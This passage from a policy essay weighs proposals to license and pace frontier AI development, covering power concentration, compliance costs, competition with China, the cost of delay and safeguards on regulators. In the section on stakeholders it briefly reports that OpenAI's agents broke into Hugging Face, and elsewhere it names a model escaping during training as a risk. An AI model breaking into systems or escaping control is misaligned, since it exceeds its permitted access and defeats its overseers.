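Governments could monitor frontier AI because few organisations can build it, but that also means few organisations have it. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, write in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a three-month head start would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's speed. A company could use that advantage in hacking, persuasion or business before anyone outside had seen the model.

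Fist and Khan call this danger speculative but note that companies have abused great power before. The United Fruit Company, for instance, successfully lobbied for a military coup in Guatemala.

Badly designed controls would increase the danger. Licensing only two developers would give them a lasting advantage. A rule that delayed only the release of models would widen the gap between the models a company uses itself and those the public can use. In both cases, inspectors could confirm that companies were obeying the rules while very few actors still held the power.

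Some people would accept this concentration of power. The essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* considers a world in which attacking is much easier than defending. It suggests that people could still use AI through a central service that refused dangerous requests, and that most might live well even under a dictator because AI would create so much abundance. That relies heavily on the goodwill of a ruler nobody could remove.

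Mowshowitz supports slowing AI development, but concedes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that this means giving some group a way to steer part of the world's future. He thinks this is a reason to find the best way to slow down rather than avoid it. Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and wants checks on both.

### Whom a licence protects

A licence would cost small developers proportionately more than large ones. No country has required one for training, so nobody has measured the cost of complying. To illustrate, suppose preparing an application costs $5 million, whatever the size of the run, and an H100 rents for $2 an hour.

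| Training run | Cost of compute | Application as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $700 million | 0.7% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | 3.6% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million | 360% |

Established companies might therefore welcome a licence that keeps out competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objects to letting him set the pace. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This interest is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the thresholds, though it doesn't make Amodei wrong about the risks. If the companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they might break competition law, which normally forbids rivals to limit output together. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult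 and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

If a licence required developers to keep model weights secure, they couldn't release open-weight models. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, argues that access to open models strengthens the wider AI ecosystem and helps the United States stay ahead. Universities that can't afford to train a large model would lose the chance to study one closely, even though they would never have needed a licence.

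The fear that licences would crush small developers and academics is largely unfounded for high thresholds like those in Lieu's kill-switch bill, because no university is likely to meet both its computing test and its revenue test. The fear is well founded for limits like those in MIRI's draft agreement, which starts requiring approval at 10²² FLOP, or about $14,000 of chip time. But high thresholds also let through efficient models that may be just as capable as those the rules cover.

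### Rivals who don't stop

In an argument that appears in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether safety advocates want to lose an arms race. He argues that if they slow AI mainly in the United States, developers elsewhere will keep going and overtake American ones.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. A 90-day wait for a licence would cut that lead by about three months. If each new American model had to wait for the one before it, a second 90-day delay would reduce the lead to about one month. These estimates assume that Chinese developers would keep up their speed, but they might slow down, since some of their progress comes from studying American models.

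China may also have different goals from the US. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in using AI throughout the economy than in building human-level AI. But companies don't always share their government's priorities. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour note that Alibaba openly aims to build superintelligence.

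Leahy and Alfour write for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence but opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States alone. They call such a ban "unilateral disarmament" and doubt it would work, because companies could build abroad or spend the money on better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model like GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, has fallen from $43,000 to $73.

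They would instead write international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to go first. The drawback is that nothing happens until then, and each country may wait for the others to join.

Yet they do think a country should ban superintelligence itself even if others don't, because a system that nobody can control also threatens the country that builds it. The disagreement over rivalry is largely about whether the winner of the race could control what it builds, since stopping means giving up an enormous advantage only if it could. Yudkowsky and Soares think leaders who believed the winner would have no control would sincerely keep to a treaty, though in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* they accept that some leaders might not believe this and that a treaty would need real enforcement.

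Amodei takes a position in between. He wants international coordination, but insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and would keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China. Withholding them would make a temporary slowdown safer for the United States but an agreement harder to reach, because China would have to accept limits proposed by people who want to keep it behind. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has already called his plan an attempt to create "regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

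### What delay costs

Amodei (2026) now wants to slow down, but he also gives one of the best arguments against delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. If Amodei is right about AI, a delay will lead to the deaths of people whom an earlier cure would have saved.

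Counting only deaths, a delay is worthwhile if:

reduction in the chance of a catastrophe × deaths in the catastrophe > years of delay × deaths AI would prevent each year

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 6 million more deaths.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | How much a one-year delay must reduce its chance |
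|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.075 percentage points |
| 100 million | 6 percentage points |
| 10 million | 60 percentage points |

Two people can agree about the benefits of AI and still disagree about a delay, because one fears extinction and the other fears a terrible but limited disaster. A delay would also have an economic cost. If AI added one percentage point to economic growth, starting a year late would leave the world about 1% poorer in every later year than it would otherwise have been, or more than $1 trillion a year at today's level of output.

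These figures probably overstate the harm from delaying new training runs, because existing models would remain in use and companies could move chips and staff to applications such as drug discovery. Amodei says that a drug candidate typically needs seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process, so speeding up that process could save far more time than a 90-day licence review would take.

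The benefit of delay is even less certain. Waiting a year helps only if people use the year to make a catastrophe less likely, not just to postpone it. Amodei believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but nobody has measured this.

Some economists argue that faster technological progress is safer. A paper quoted in the newsletter article *AI acceleration* argues that new technology often reduces danger, as vaccines do, and that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. It concludes that, over the long run, people concerned about survival should usually favour speed. This may well be true of technology in general, but it is weak support for speeding up AI, whose safeguards are already falling behind.

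### Limits on the people in charge

Proposals for control usually come with safeguards against abuse. Each would prevent a different problem, and most have a price.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | What it would miss or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a court | Officials stopping a run for political reasons | Slower action in an emergency |
| Independent inspectors | A developer or government hiding bad results | Little protection if either can dismiss them |
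| Duty to publish decisions | Secret favours for particular companies | Decisions that rest on classified evidence |
| Expiry dates | Emergency powers becoming permanent by default | Routine renewal without debate |
| High thresholds | Burdens on universities and small companies | Efficient models below the line |
| Inspection of state projects | Governments exempting themselves | Access to military secrets |

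Amodei would also limit the power to block models to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If courts enforced this limit, a government could not use the power to punish a company for its chatbot's political opinions. He proposes that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. Otherwise, a right of appeal might be of little use to a small company facing a regulator with much better AI.

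Publication duties are probably the least burdensome of these safeguards. Such a duty would have given the public the records of chip approvals for China without the wait for a committee chairman to release them. The Institute for Progress recommends public disclosure in most cases, with some especially sensitive information going only to the government. Under its proposal, companies would have to disclose how they manage risks but could choose whether to publish technical details of their progress.

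Governments are less likely to accept inspection of their own projects than any other safeguard. Judges or legislators with security clearance could do some of the inspecting, but they might hesitate to stop a project that the military considered vital. Foreign inspectors would have less reason to hesitate, which is one argument for a treaty over a purely national licence.

### Who wants binding control, and who doesn't

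In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter known as "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but they didn't ask for a slowdown yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages in support. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by someone who didn't sign, agrees with the letter. It expresses fear that rapid change will strain a fragile society and that competition and debt will push the leading companies to rush.

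Amodei went further in September, calling for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He warned that more powerful agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months, the Indian Express reports. Sam Altman agreed that companies need to pace frontier development. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right", which doesn't commit him to any policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

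These executives want time for safety work, while MIRI and ControlAI want governments to prohibit superintelligence. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), a new group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development and has started a campaign, costing at least $1 million, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

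The Trump administration is the most powerful opponent of binding control. AP reports that Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and the American stock market, and encourages companies to police themselves. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, has long argued that governments should regulate particular uses of AI, industry by industry, rather than the technology itself. That approach works for a faulty medical program, but it would not cover a model that escaped during training, before anyone had put it to use.

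#### Five tests for a policy

Fist and Khan take the risks seriously without endorsing a slowdown now. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages. They would define in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, and move resources to safety work and useful applications only if companies crossed that line. Until then, they want policies that pass five tests. A licence for the largest training runs is not among their 23 recommendations, and it would pass only some of the tests:

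| Test | Would a licence for the largest runs pass? |
|---|---|
| Targets only work that could cause serious, irreversible harm | Partly, since a compute threshold also covers harmless models |
| Hardly slows the spread of existing AI | Yes |
| Costs little, or has other benefits, if the danger proves small | Not if reviews leave large clusters idle |
| Doesn't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage | Yes within one country, but not between countries |
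| Doesn't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse | Only with strong safeguards |

Their alternatives are much cheaper. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year, and has previously suggested a staff of 184. The imagined developer with 145,000 H100s would lose $84 million in 12 days if its chips stood idle. A better-funded CAISI could also judge applications if a licence became necessary later.

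#### What voters think

In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In the November elections, when AI strongly influenced many people's votes, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. These results show broad unease, but they are weak evidence of support for training licences. Someone can vote against a data centre because of electricity bills, or think AI is developing too fast and still not trust the government to decide who may build it.
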